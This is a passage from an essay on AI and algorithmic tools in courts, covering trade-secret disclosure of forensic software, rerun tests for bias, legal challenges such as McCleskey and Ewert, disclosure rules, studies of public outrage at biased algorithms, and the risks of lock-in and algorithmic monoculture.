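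Developers say that disclosure would let competitors copy their work and discourage investment. Wexler replies that some competitors disclose their code and do well. STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, lets defence experts examine its code under a court order that forbids them to share it, and claimed 54 per cent of the American market in 2017. HunchLab, which competed with PredPol in predictive policing, used open-source code and published its list of inputs. New York City's medical examiner, a public body, also fought for years to withhold a DNA program written with public money. When a federal judge ordered its release to one defendant, expert witnesses promptly found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors.

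Wexler would abolish the privilege in criminal cases and rely on protective orders like the one STRmix accepts. Businesses already use such orders when they sue each other. The orders would have solved Robinson's problem and perhaps Loomis's, but they do less to enable public criticism. An expert who finds a fault under a protective order may be unable to tell other defendants about it, and each of them would then have to pay someone to find it again. According to Wexler's CV (2025), the article was twice proposed for codification in the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021, which Congress did not pass.

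### Tools that nobody has publicly evaluated

Most people affected by a tool will never hire an expert, so they depend on someone else having tested it. In Britain that has rarely happened, at least in public. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, identified 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system. Seven had a published evaluation, 37 had none, and one had an evaluation in progress. Of the 27 tools in live use, 22 had none. Academics carried out three of the seven published evaluations, the government carried out three on tools it had developed, and a vendor paid for the other.

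These figures do not show that the tools are biased or untested, since agencies may have tested them without publishing the results. The review also concentrates on administrative, civil and family justice, where most tools transcribe hearings, search documents or schedule cases. Poor testing is much less dangerous in a scheduling tool than in a sentencing tool. But Sargeant found no study of a UK justice setting that examined what happened to people whose cases had gone through an AI-assisted process. Evaluators mostly asked staff whether the tool saved them time.

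Outsiders cannot easily examine these tools. The makers of only 13 of the 45 tools say what kind of model they use, and 11 of those 13 tools run on proprietary general-purpose models such as OpenAI's. A researcher can test such a model by giving it cases, but cannot inspect its training data or internal settings.

Criminal justice is no more open. A survey of British tools, *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools Deployed in the Criminal Justice* (2022), found that information was hard to obtain and often too thin for a proper evaluation. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025) supplemented public information with interviews with police, government and legal bodies to list the tools that exist.

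To challenge a decision on these grounds, a litigant also has to know that software played a part in it. Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025. That September, according to Sargeant, a tax tribunal judge became the first to confirm in a reported decision that they had used Copilot, which had summarised the parties' documents. The losing side could at least compare the summary with the originals, which a litigant would have no reason to do if the judge hadn't mentioned using the software.

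### Running the same case twice

In all these examples, somebody kept the system closed. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove than it is with human decision-makers. They accept that even a mathematician may be unable to say why a complex model gave a particular answer. But someone who wants to prove discrimination may not need that explanation, because it can be enough to change one fact, run the case again and see whether the answer changes.

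Nobody can do this with a judge, who cannot forget a defendant and then hear the same case with a different name on the file. A critic has to compare different cases instead, and that takes a great many of them. Suppose a judge detains 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, although the two sets of cases are equally serious. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs about

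n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

cases from each group. Few judges decide that many comparable cases in a short time, and the judge's defenders can always say that the cases differed in some way the researcher missed. With a risk score that gives the same output for the same input, a single file run twice shows the exact effect of the changed fact.

The test has limits. Changing a defendant's race will have no effect on a tool that does not use race, and most risk tools do not. The tester would have to change possible proxies, such as the defendant's district, and then argue about whether the district should matter. A language model may give different answers to identical files, so the tester has to run each version many times. The test also examines only the software. In Kentucky, much of the racial gap came from judges' responses to the recommendations,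 which a tester cannot rerun.

The critic also needs three things that software does not supply by itself:

- **Access.** The test has to use the version that was used in the case, with the same settings. Suppliers of language models often replace them, so a court that does not keep the version, the instructions and the input may leave nothing to rerun.
- **Data.** To find out whether a score is too high for some group, the critic needs many people's scores and a record of what those people did afterwards.
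- **A legal right to use the result.** A court has to accept the disparity as grounds for a remedy.

Kleinberg and colleagues agree that the benefits depend on appropriate requirements. The COMPAS dispute shows how much a critic can learn when some of those requirements are not met. Without seeing the formula, ProPublica found the gap in false positive rates from public records, but those records were not enough to explain it. Secrecy is therefore a greater obstacle for someone like Rodríguez, who needs to know why a single score is high, than for a newsroom looking for a pattern. Even so, ProPublica's findings did not lead to a new sentence for Loomis.

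### How much scrutiny human judges receive

Losing parties can attack a human judge's reasons on appeal. An article described in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) treats this ability to challenge reasons as the basis of a court's authority. It argues that a judgment binds the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification specific to their case. On this view, a statistical model cannot provide that justification, however accurate it is, because it produces correlations. A tool may therefore support a judge's reasoning but not replace it, which is roughly the rule Wisconsin adopted.

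A judge's reasons help expose mistakes of law but are much less useful for exposing bias, since a biased judge can usually find a respectable reason for a harsh sentence. Wisconsin defendants who say that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. In *State v. Harris*, which Bradley cites, a father complained that the judge had criticised him for being unemployed while his child's mother worked. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the remarks had a reasonable connection to proper considerations. He lost even with the judge's words on the record, so a defendant who suspects an unspoken bias has very little chance of success.

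#### A pattern that did not count

Statistics about other cases have not helped much either. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. After accounting for dozens of other factors, it found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants charged with killing white victims as for those charged with killing Black victims. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against him five to four, because he had not proved that someone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

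This precedent weakens both sides of the debate about AI. It weakens the fear that software will protect courts from criticism, because the legal system had already rejected some of the best evidence of racial bias anyone had collected. But *McCleskey* also limits what an audit of software can achieve. If a tool ignores race and still gives Black defendants higher scores, its maker can say that nobody intended the difference. The rerun test provides better evidence than McCleskey had, but a court that demands proof of discriminatory purpose may find it just as irrelevant.

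France has gone further and restricted the research itself. A 2019 law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse judges' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work. The law's defenders say that published profiles would let litigants put pressure on judges or shop for a favourable one, and both are real dangers. Researchers can still study French judgments without identifying the judges. But many of the best American studies of bail depend on comparing one judge with another, and a researcher who did that in France using the judges' names would risk prosecution. No comparable rule prevents a French researcher from measuring patterns in automated decisions.

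#### Suing a judge who relied on AI

Judges also have legal protection that software companies lack. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, discussed earlier, a Nevada state judge had allegedly left an order entirely to AI. The plaintiff argued that judicial immunity should not apply, because a decision made without human judgment was not the act of a judge. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected this argument in 2026. Issuing a decision in a pending case is a normal judicial act, so immunity applied even if the allegation was true.

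The ruling does not establish that the state judge used AI or that doing so would have been lawful. A losing party can still appeal, but immunity removes one of the few ways that party might have found out how the order was written, because a lawsuit that goes ahead usually lets each side demand documents from the other. An appeal court normally sees only the record of the case, which may not show that a program wrote the order.

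### California's alternative to *McCleskey*

*McCleskey* concerned the US Constitution, so states can still accept statistical evidence under their own laws. California did so in its Racial Justice Act of 2020, which later legislation extended to past convictions. Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, explains how the law works. A defendant may show that people of their race in the county faced more serious charges or received heavier sentences than people of other races in similar cases. The defendant must first present facts showing a "substantial likelihood" of a violation. The defence can then ask prosecutors for data, and the court decides the claim at a hearing.

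Statistical claims have proved difficult to win. According to Komarla, a state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had held a hearing on such a claim and ruled on its merits. The courts denied two of the claims, rejecting the expert's method and faulting the defence for not naming individuals whom prosecutors had treated differently for similar conduct. Many defendants never get that far because they cannot afford a statistician.

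Komarla founded Redo.io, a non-profit that tries to lower that cost. Its website holds 95,000 California prison records obtained through a public records request. A lawyer chooses a county, an offence and a sentencing outcome, and ordinary software calculates the disparity. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then writes a report explaining the figures. Komarla estimates that this takes an hour and costs the lawyer nothing, compared with weeks and thousands of dollars for the usual process.

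One of the measures is relative risk, the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in another. Suppose 60 of 200 non-white defendants convicted of robbery in some county received an extra penalty for carrying a gun, compared with 20 of 100 white defendants. The rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the relative risk is 1.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.96 to 2.34, which includes 1, the value that would mean no disparity. If a lawyer told the court only that non-white defendants were 50 per cent more likely to get the penalty, prosecutors could easily reply that the data are also consistent with no disparity.

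Komarla had people with training in statistics grade 30 reports by GPT-5-mini on a scale from 0 to 1. The reports averaged 0.8 for explaining confidence intervals but only about 0.6 for explaining what the sample size meant, their lowest score. They got full marks for attributing disparities to the justice system rather than to any group's supposed criminality, as the instructions required. The evaluation came from the tool's own founder and did not test whether the reports helped anyone in court. The records also leave out everyone who did not go to prison.

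Re and Solow-Niederman expected technical complexity to exclude ordinary critics. Komarla's project suggests AI could also help those critics, though so far it has helped with the easier part of the work. The courts in the two failed claims objected to the method and to the lack of individual comparisons, and a better-written report would not have answered either objection.

### Eighteen years in Canada

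The clearest successful challenge to a risk tool comes from Canada. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving a life sentence, objected to five psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their makers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service broke the law by continuing to use the tools without checking whether they did.

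Ewert won because a Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. He therefore did not have to prove that the tools were biased, which would have required data he did not have. It was enough that the service had known of the concern for years and had not investigated it. Re and Solow-Niederman feared that data would remain the default basis for decisions until a critic discredited it. The Canadian statute put part of that burden on the institution using the data. Ewert's constitutional claims, which would have required more proof from him, failed.

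He first raised the issue through the prison's complaints process in 2000. A trial judge agreed with him in 2015, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2016, and in June 2018 the Supreme Court declared that the service had breached its duty. The court did not order the service to stop using the tools or to reconsider its past decisions about him. A successful challenge is possible, but for most prisoners a remedy that takes 18 years would arrive after their release. The tools were conventional questionnaires and scoring sheets whose contents experts could examine, so the delay had little to do with computers.

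### Rules that require disclosure

Idaho has dealt with secrecy most directly. A 2019 state law requires the records used to build and validate a pretrial risk tool to be open to public inspection and testing. Defendants may see all the data and calculations behind their own scores, and nobody may use a trade secret claim to block that access. The law gives defendants the access that Rodríguez lacked and outside researchers the data they need. It does not specify what disparity would make a tool unlawful, so a defendant who finds one still needs a legal argument from another source.

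The Idaho law also covers only pretrial tools, so it does not help defendants at sentencing. Bradley notes in *Loomis* that Idaho's presentence reports often have to include recidivism rates for different levels of risk. Such a law would not have helped Loomis either, because his complaint was about sentencing.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if courts use them to help research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to facts. Makers of such systems will have to examine their training data for bias, document how the systems work, and design them to keep logs and allow human oversight. People significantly affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU agreed that year, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

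Once the requirements apply, the logs should make it easier to rerun a disputed case. But most of the documentation goes to regulators and the court that uses the system, so litigants will depend on a regulator's willingness to act. The Act also exempts purely administrative uses, such as anonymising judgments. Litigants could therefore find out less about a program that summarises evidence if it counts as administrative rather than as research into the facts.

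India's draft court rules would protect defendants from risk scores by banning them. A defendant would only have to show that the court had used a score, without having to understand its formula or hire a statistician. For tools that remain lawful, the draft relies on assessments before approval and periodic audits, which would help litigants much more if courts published the results.

Dhananjaya Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, has proposed a further condition, that litigants should be told whenever a court uses AI in their case. This was one of five tests for AI in courts that he set out in a speech in November 2026, as Jha reports in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*. The speech has no legal force, but giving notice takes little effort, and without it people may not know that they have anything to challenge.

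All of these rules rely partly on a human to check the software's work, and there is little evidence about how effective that check is. Sargeant found that the developers of 17 of the 45 British tools describe a human review of the output, the developers of 10 describe none, and the rest do not make clear whether there is one. No evaluation of a tool in use in the UK had tested whether the review was effective. If courts kept the software's drafts, an appeal court could see what the judge had changed, and researchers could see whether judges corrected the drafts equally often for different groups of litigants.

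## Whether people object less to biased machines

A right to challenge a decision does little good if nobody wants to use it. Re and Solow-Niederman expected an algorithm's scientific appearance to reassure many observers, which would weaken criticism even of a system that anyone could inspect. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea, mostly by comparing people's reactions to short stories in which either a machine or a human does the same thing.

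### An algorithm that rejected women

The most direct test is by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. Their eight studies concern hiring, not courts. In the usual scenario, many women apply for software jobs at a company, but it hires almost none of them. An audit traces the problem to the first stage of selection, where either an algorithm or a human resources specialist scores applications from one to five stars and systematically rates women lower. A committee of executives makes the final choice, but it sees only the highest-rated applications.

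Seven of the studies compared an algorithm with a human:

| People analysed | What they rated | Algorithm | Human | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 in the US | Prejudiced motive (0–100) | 54.0 | 72.4 | 0.69 |
| 770 in the US | Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61.1 | 73.4 | 0.42 |
| 458 in the US | Outrage at the company (0–100) | 64.5 | 60.2 | not significant |
| 211 in the US | Negative view of the company (0–100) | 54.4 | 59.7 | significant, no d given |
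| 155 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage (1–7) | 6.16 | 6.60 | 0.34 |
| 783 in the US and Canada | Outrage (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.28 |
| 225 men in the US and Canada | Company's legal liability (0–100) | 49.1 | 66.6 | 0.61 |

Cohen's d, the effect size, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. A d of 0.42 means that if one person read about the human and another about the algorithm, the first would be more outraged in about 62 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The algorithm therefore reduced people's outrage but did not come close to removing it.

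In two of the studies, the difference in outrage was not significant at first, so Bigman and colleagues registered a larger sample and added participants. Adding people after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely. But they also ran five replications, covering race and age as well as gender, and in all five people were less outraged at the algorithm. The effect sizes ranged from 0.26, in a sample of about 1,500 people in the UK, to 0.80 in the smallest sample.

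#### Nobody meant it

Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged by biased machines because they see less prejudice behind a machine's decision. Among the 770 Americans, the difference in outrage disappeared once the analysis accounted for how prejudiced each person thought the decision-maker was. That is only a correlation, so another study varied what people knew about the algorithm's makers. When a firm known for treating women badly had written the software, outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as for a human. When the firm was run by women and paid both sexes equally, outrage averaged 4.96.

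The remaining study complicates the explanation. It compared two descriptions of the same algorithm, as a calculating tool or as something like a person with tastes and opinions. People rated the humanlike version as more prejudiced (60 against 46 out of 100) but were no more outraged by it (52 for both). Bigman and colleagues suggest that people also trust and forgive a humanlike machine more, and that this cancelled out the extra anger.

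This differs from Re and Solow-Niederman's account, in which science impresses the public. People did rate the algorithm as much more objective than the human, 51 against 25, even after reading that it had discriminated. But the evidence on outrage suggests that people object less because there is no one to blame, more than because they respect science. The effect did not depend on ignorance of AI either, since among the Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew most about AI showed the largest drop in outrage and those who said they knew least showed none. The workers who said they knew most may have reasoned that faulty software is easier to fix than a prejudiced colleague, in which case they were not wrong to be less outraged.

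The result on legal liability also needs care, because the researchers told participants that the women were suing for *intentional* discrimination, which requires proof of prejudice. Someone who thinks software has no intentions could find the company less liable just by applying that rule. The researchers did not ask about disparate impact, which needs no such proof. The finding is still a warning for places where the law requires proof of intent, as the US Supreme Court did in *McCleskey*, because a jury that looks for a prejudiced person and finds only a program may look no further.

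All the scenarios also stated as fact that the algorithm or the human had discriminated. In a court, somebody has to suspect bias before anyone can prove it. People who consider a risk score objective may never ask for an audit, so the experiments could understate how much a scientific appearance protects a system. They could also overstate it for courts, where a biased decision can mean prison and people may be less forgiving. Bigman and colleagues expect similar results for sentencing and parole but did not test either.

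### Studies that found the reverse

One of the same researchers soon reported an opposite result. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a psychology conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), described four studies with 1,252 participants. People thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act.

The experiment on the makers' reputation suggests how this could happen. On a seven-point scale, people rated the human's prejudice at 5.1, the algorithm's at 4.2 if they knew nothing about its makers, and 5.05 if the makers were sexist. Assumptions about the makers can close almost all of the gap. Reversing it would take something more, such as people hesitating to call a woman sexist for rejecting another woman. Public awareness of biased algorithms may also have grown between the two sets of studies. These are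 guesses, and eight studies with replications deserve more weight than a short conference abstract. But the conflicting results make it unsafe to assume that people will always be less outraged by biased machines. They might object to a tool that newspapers have already called racist as much as they would to a biased human.

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, used a task closer to a court's risk score. They showed 179 people ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the person would repay. After each prediction, participants learned whether it had been right. Half believed a credit analyst had made the predictions, and half believed a statistical model had. In both the biased and unbiased conditions, four predictions were wrong, all of them rating creditworthy people as bad risks. Those four people were two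 men and two women in the unbiased condition, and all women in the biased condition.

People rated the model as less fair and less accurate than the analyst, although their predictions were identical. Biased mistakes tended to widen the gap, and people rated a biased analyst about the same as an unbiased model. If the model's scientific appearance had reassured people, they would have rated it higher than the analyst.

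The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Mok and colleagues asked about fairness, not anger. When Bigman and colleagues asked how fair AeonTech's hiring had been, people rated it about 18 out of 100 with the algorithm and 20 with the human, which was not a significant difference. People can think a decision is unfair without being angry at anyone. Mok and colleagues' participants also watched the mistakes happen one by one, and earlier research suggests that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human after seeing it err. A judge who follows many cases might have that experience, but defendants, who usually see one score, do not.

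### How fair people think AI judges are

Experiments about courts have mostly measured trust and fairness. The best-known, *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), asked 1,710 Americans about a fictional man who was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

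On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair. The size of this gap did not clearly depend on whether the dispute was about a camera or years in prison. A second experiment with 5,086 people used only the bail case and found a gap of 0.58 points. A hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and an understandable decision by 0.30, with no detectable difference between human and machine. The arithmetic works out neatly:

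−0.58 + 0.29 + 0.30 ≈ 0

An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision therefore seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither. This comparison is realistic because many human decisions are made without a hearing.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia attribute 29 per cent of the gap to doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and 27 per cent to doubts about its thoroughness, but only 12 per cent to whether it understood John's perspective and 2 per cent to whether he had a voice. These shares rest on strong assumptions about how the beliefs affect one another. If the shares are roughly right, public distrust could shrink as people come to believe that AI is accurate. That could happen without the system becoming fairer, because a system can be accurate on average and still biased.

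Giving reasons can also narrow the fairness gap between human and automated decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, presented 4,250 people in Germany with decisions on a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and admission to a university course. Some versions gave no reason or merely referred to "applicable regulations". Others explained how the criteria applied to the applicant, or what would have had to be different for the applicant to succeed. These individual explanations largely closed the gap.

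The researchers wrote the reasons themselves, so the experiment could not test whether people noticed a false reason. This limitation matters for language models because their incomplete explanations might make a biased ruling look fairer than it is.

Other safeguards seem to reassure people less. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, surveyed reactions to companies' algorithmic decisions. Notices and impact statements generally did not make the decisions seem more legitimate, while good outcomes did. They found more promise in stronger measures, such as a chance to appeal. That is fairly encouraging for courts, because an appeal can correct a mistake as well as calm the person who complains about it.

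#### Adding a human

In most courts that use AI, a judge still signs the decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 people, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. Letting a human review the algorithm's recommendation and make the final decision eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the human barely looked at the case. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated decisions by AI judges as less fair, but viewed joint decisions by a human and an AI much like human ones.

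Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call the danger "human-washing", meaning that nominal supervision makes a flawed system look legitimate. This is better evidence that biased machines are shielded from objections than anything about the prestige of science. People distrust the machine, but a judge's signature removes that distrust whether or not the judge did any work. India's draft rules and Wisconsin's restrictions on COMPAS both rely on a human making the decision. If the public cannot tell a careful review from a token one, public pressure will not ensure that the review is careful.

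The reassurance was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. Bigman and colleagues found a hint of a similar pattern in their UK sample. Men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women, while the reduction among women was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. In both cases, the people with more reason to expect bias were harder to reassure. Some critics therefore remain, though they may be a minority without much influence over the courts.

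### Distrust before, anger after

People can distrust AI judges in general and still feel less anger when one produces a biased result. John Smith's story contained no sign of bias, so it measures only distrust, while AeonTech's story mainly measures how people react to proven wrongdoing.

Distrust matters most before a court adopts a system, when it can stop the purchase or lead legislators to ban the tool. Once the system is running, reform depends more on how people react when somebody exposes a biased result. Anger helps because it prompts people who were not harmed to support those who were. Less anger at biased results is therefore the more worrying finding for premise 3.

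However, the study of outrage at the company suggests that anger at the use of an algorithm can offset the milder reaction to its discrimination. Before hearing of any discrimination, people were already angrier at AeonTech for using an algorithm (24 out of 100) than for using a human (11). News of the discrimination added about 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the human. The totals, 64.5 and 60.2, were not significantly different. A company or court facing protests has to deal with the total outrage, and using an algorithm did not reduce AeonTech's total.

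This balance may not last. If people got used to algorithms and their initial anger fell to 11, while discrimination still added only 41 points, the total would be 52 for the algorithm against 60 for the human. Re and Solow-Niederman expect a similar shift, since they think a public used to codified justice will want more of it. A human signature might remove the initial distrust much sooner. None of these experiments tested how people react when a judge approves a biased AI recommendation, which is the case courts are most likely to face.

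Reform can also come about without anger. The Norwegian technology workers were less outraged at the algorithm, but there was no significant difference in how strongly they wanted an apology, an internal audit or more effort to hire women. However, a study of 155 people would often have missed a difference as large as the one in outrage, so this is weak evidence that people want reform just as much when they are less outraged.

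All these studies used questionnaires, and the participants were bystanders, not people who had lost a case. None of them had to file a complaint, pay for an appeal or join a march. Outside such studies, people do sometimes protest against a machine's decisions. In August 2020, students in England protested against an algorithm that had lowered many of their exam grades, and the government abandoned those grades within days. But the students all got their results at the same time and could compare them with their teachers' assessments, whereas defendants get their scores one by one and often have nothing to compare them with.

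Appeal rates would be better evidence than questionnaires or famous cases, but only with a fair comparison. The Chinese government claims that people accept 98 per cent of its online courts' rulings without appeal, but this does not show how many would have appealed if a human judge had decided the same cases. A court could make a fair comparison by randomly assigning similar small claims to a judge working alone or a judge with an AI draft, telling the parties which they had, and counting the appeals. It would also need to know which rulings were wrong, because fewer appeals might mean either that litigants had stopped objecting to bad decisions or that there were fewer bad decisions.

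## Whether a biased system becomes hard to change

A bench of human judges changes even without deliberate reform, because judges age, have new experiences, and are replaced when they leave or die. Re and Solow-Niederman give the example of the US Supreme Court, which seemed to shift its views immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again when the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public. They doubt that an AI judge would do the same, and this doubt is one reason for premise 4, that adoption is hard to reverse.

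Suppose 60 per cent of a state's judges undervalue testimony from some group. Each year 5 per cent of the bench is replaced, and only 30 per cent of the new judges share the habit. After 14 years about half the bench is new, and the share of judges with the habit has fallen to about 45 per cent. A model that learned the majority's habit from the old rulings and was never retrained would still have it. The example assumes that new judges are less biased than the ones they replace. If governments keep appointing people like those who left, turnover won't reduce the bias among judges either.

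### Why courts keep old software

Rebecca Crootof's *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* argues that path dependence, bureaucratic inertia and lobbying make a program as hard to change as a statute. Path dependence means that earlier choices make later alternatives more expensive. A court that has built its forms, databases and staff training around one tool has to redo all of them to switch. Inertia sets in because few officials gain anything by reopening a settled purchase. Lobbying favours the vendor, who has a contract to lose, over defendants, who are scattered and mostly poor. Crootof warns of a "technological deep state" that could resist a new government's policies.

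In addition, a court pays the full cost of replacing a tool, while defendants bear most of the harm from keeping it. If replacement costs $2 million and keeping the tool does $5 million worth of harm, doing nothing still looks better in the court's own accounts.

Crootof also worries that rules in software are hard to see. She cites an experiment in which programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. Programs written to follow the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average, while those written to follow its intent issued an average of 1.5 for the same driving. The programmers had to decide whether driving four miles an hour over the limit deserved a ticket, and whether several violations close together counted as one. An official who inherits the program may never learn that anyone made those decisions, and may therefore have no reason to reconsider them.

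Leaving a human in charge may not help much. Courts expect judges to override a program in exceptional cases, but when social attitudes change, the program's unfair results become routine. Judges would then have to override it so often that there would be little point in using it. Judges may also lose the skills they no longer practise.

Crootof accepts that lock-in can be useful, as in a constitution that is deliberately hard to amend. A legislature could use software to lock in a protection, such as a rule against detaining people merely because they cannot afford bail. She bases her predictions on how institutions usually behave and gives no measurements from courts.

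### One model in many courts

Lock-in matters more if every court is locked into the same system. When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) attributes this partly to cost, since few institutions can afford to build their own systems.

A shared model can make bias harder to detect even if it does not increase the average amount of bias. Suppose one tool in ten is badly biased. If ten courts each choose a tool at random, on average one court gets a biased tool, and its decisions can be compared with those of the other nine. If all ten courts adopt the same randomly chosen tool, there is a 90 per cent chance that none has a biased tool and a 10 per cent chance that all do. The average is still one court, but if the shared tool is biased, there is no neighbouring court with a better tool to compare against.

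Buying from different vendors may provide less variety than it seems to. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Some of this overlap would occur even among unrelated models, because some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone and any sensible forecaster will miss the same surprising events.

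#### Meeting the same mistake again

A defendant who has faced one judge may later come before a sentencing court, an appeal court and a parole board. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure how often errors fall on the same people. They divide the share of people whom every system misjudges by the share expected by chance. If a bail tool and a parole tool each misjudge 10 per cent of people, about 1 per cent would be misjudged by both by chance. If about 4 per cent are misjudged by both, the measure is 4.

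In experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same data generally misjudged the same people more often than models trained on separate samples did. Building models on the same base model had mixed effects. These repeated errors were also more concentrated on individuals than on racial groups, so an audit that compares only racial averages could miss a person whom every system misjudges.

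The main defence of monoculture, where many decision-makers share an algorithm, comes from Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which is mostly about hiring. They point out that if 90 employers each have one job and 100 people apply, ten people will go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. This reply works well for hiring but poorly for bail, because courts do not have a fixed number of releases to hand out. Hedden and Raghavan note that the reply fails if each decision-maker accepts everyone above a fixed score, which is roughly how a bail cut-off works.

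Their other point applies better to courts. Discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm produces all the outcomes than when many algorithms interact to produce them. An auditor who proves a fault in a shared bail tool has proved it for every county that uses the tool, whereas fifty different tools would each need a separate audit.

#### Fewer rulings that disagree

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member than the one it replaces. Independent decision-makers can together have more information than one central system. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies this to law, warning that courts that share a model could create bad precedents and overlook new legal trends. The theorem does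 not transfer directly because it concerns employers competing for the same candidates, and courts do not compete for litigants.

The reason to expect harm is more direct in common law countries, where judges develop the law through their rulings. Suppose 1 judge in 20 would accept a new argument about tenants' rights. If 100 tenants raise it before different judges, the chance that at least one wins is over 99 per cent. An appeal court then has two lines of reasoning to compare. If one model drafts all 100 rulings, every draft rejects the argument and the judges accept the drafts, the appeal court has only one line of reasoning. A commentary on the Canadian legal site Slaw warns that judges' growing use of language models could hold back the common law in this way.

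Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) provide some evidence in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. They asked 500 people and 26 models for figures on 25 legal questions, such as how long a traffic stop should take. About half the people gave a reasonable figure and the rest an ideal one, while the models gave only reasonable figures. Judging by the typical distance of an answer from the median, which the researchers list for 22 of the questions, the models' answers were more tightly clustered than people's on 13 questions, equally clustered on four and more scattered on five. Most models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home.

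The models also leaned towards governments and companies:

| Reasonable amount (median answer) | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |

Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. If courts everywhere consulted such models, the same lean would appear in all of them.

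But the models may have been recalling law instead of judging what is reasonable. US immigration law generally sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The people in the study were members of the public, and judges might have given the legal figures too. The researchers told the models not to reason before answering.

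Some evidence suggests that AI systems are not uniform enough. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes AI tools that give lawyers conflicting answers to the same question, much like the unstable rulings that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found. This inconsistency would spare some litigants from a shared error. It would not replace judicial dissent, though, because a ruling that changes when the system is run again is not a considered view that later judges could develop.

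### Correcting every court at once

Bias can be easier to correct in software than in judges. If a developer finds that a tool gives too much weight to old convictions, one update can correct it overnight in every courtroom that uses it. Persuading 500 judges to change the same habit could take years, and some would never change.

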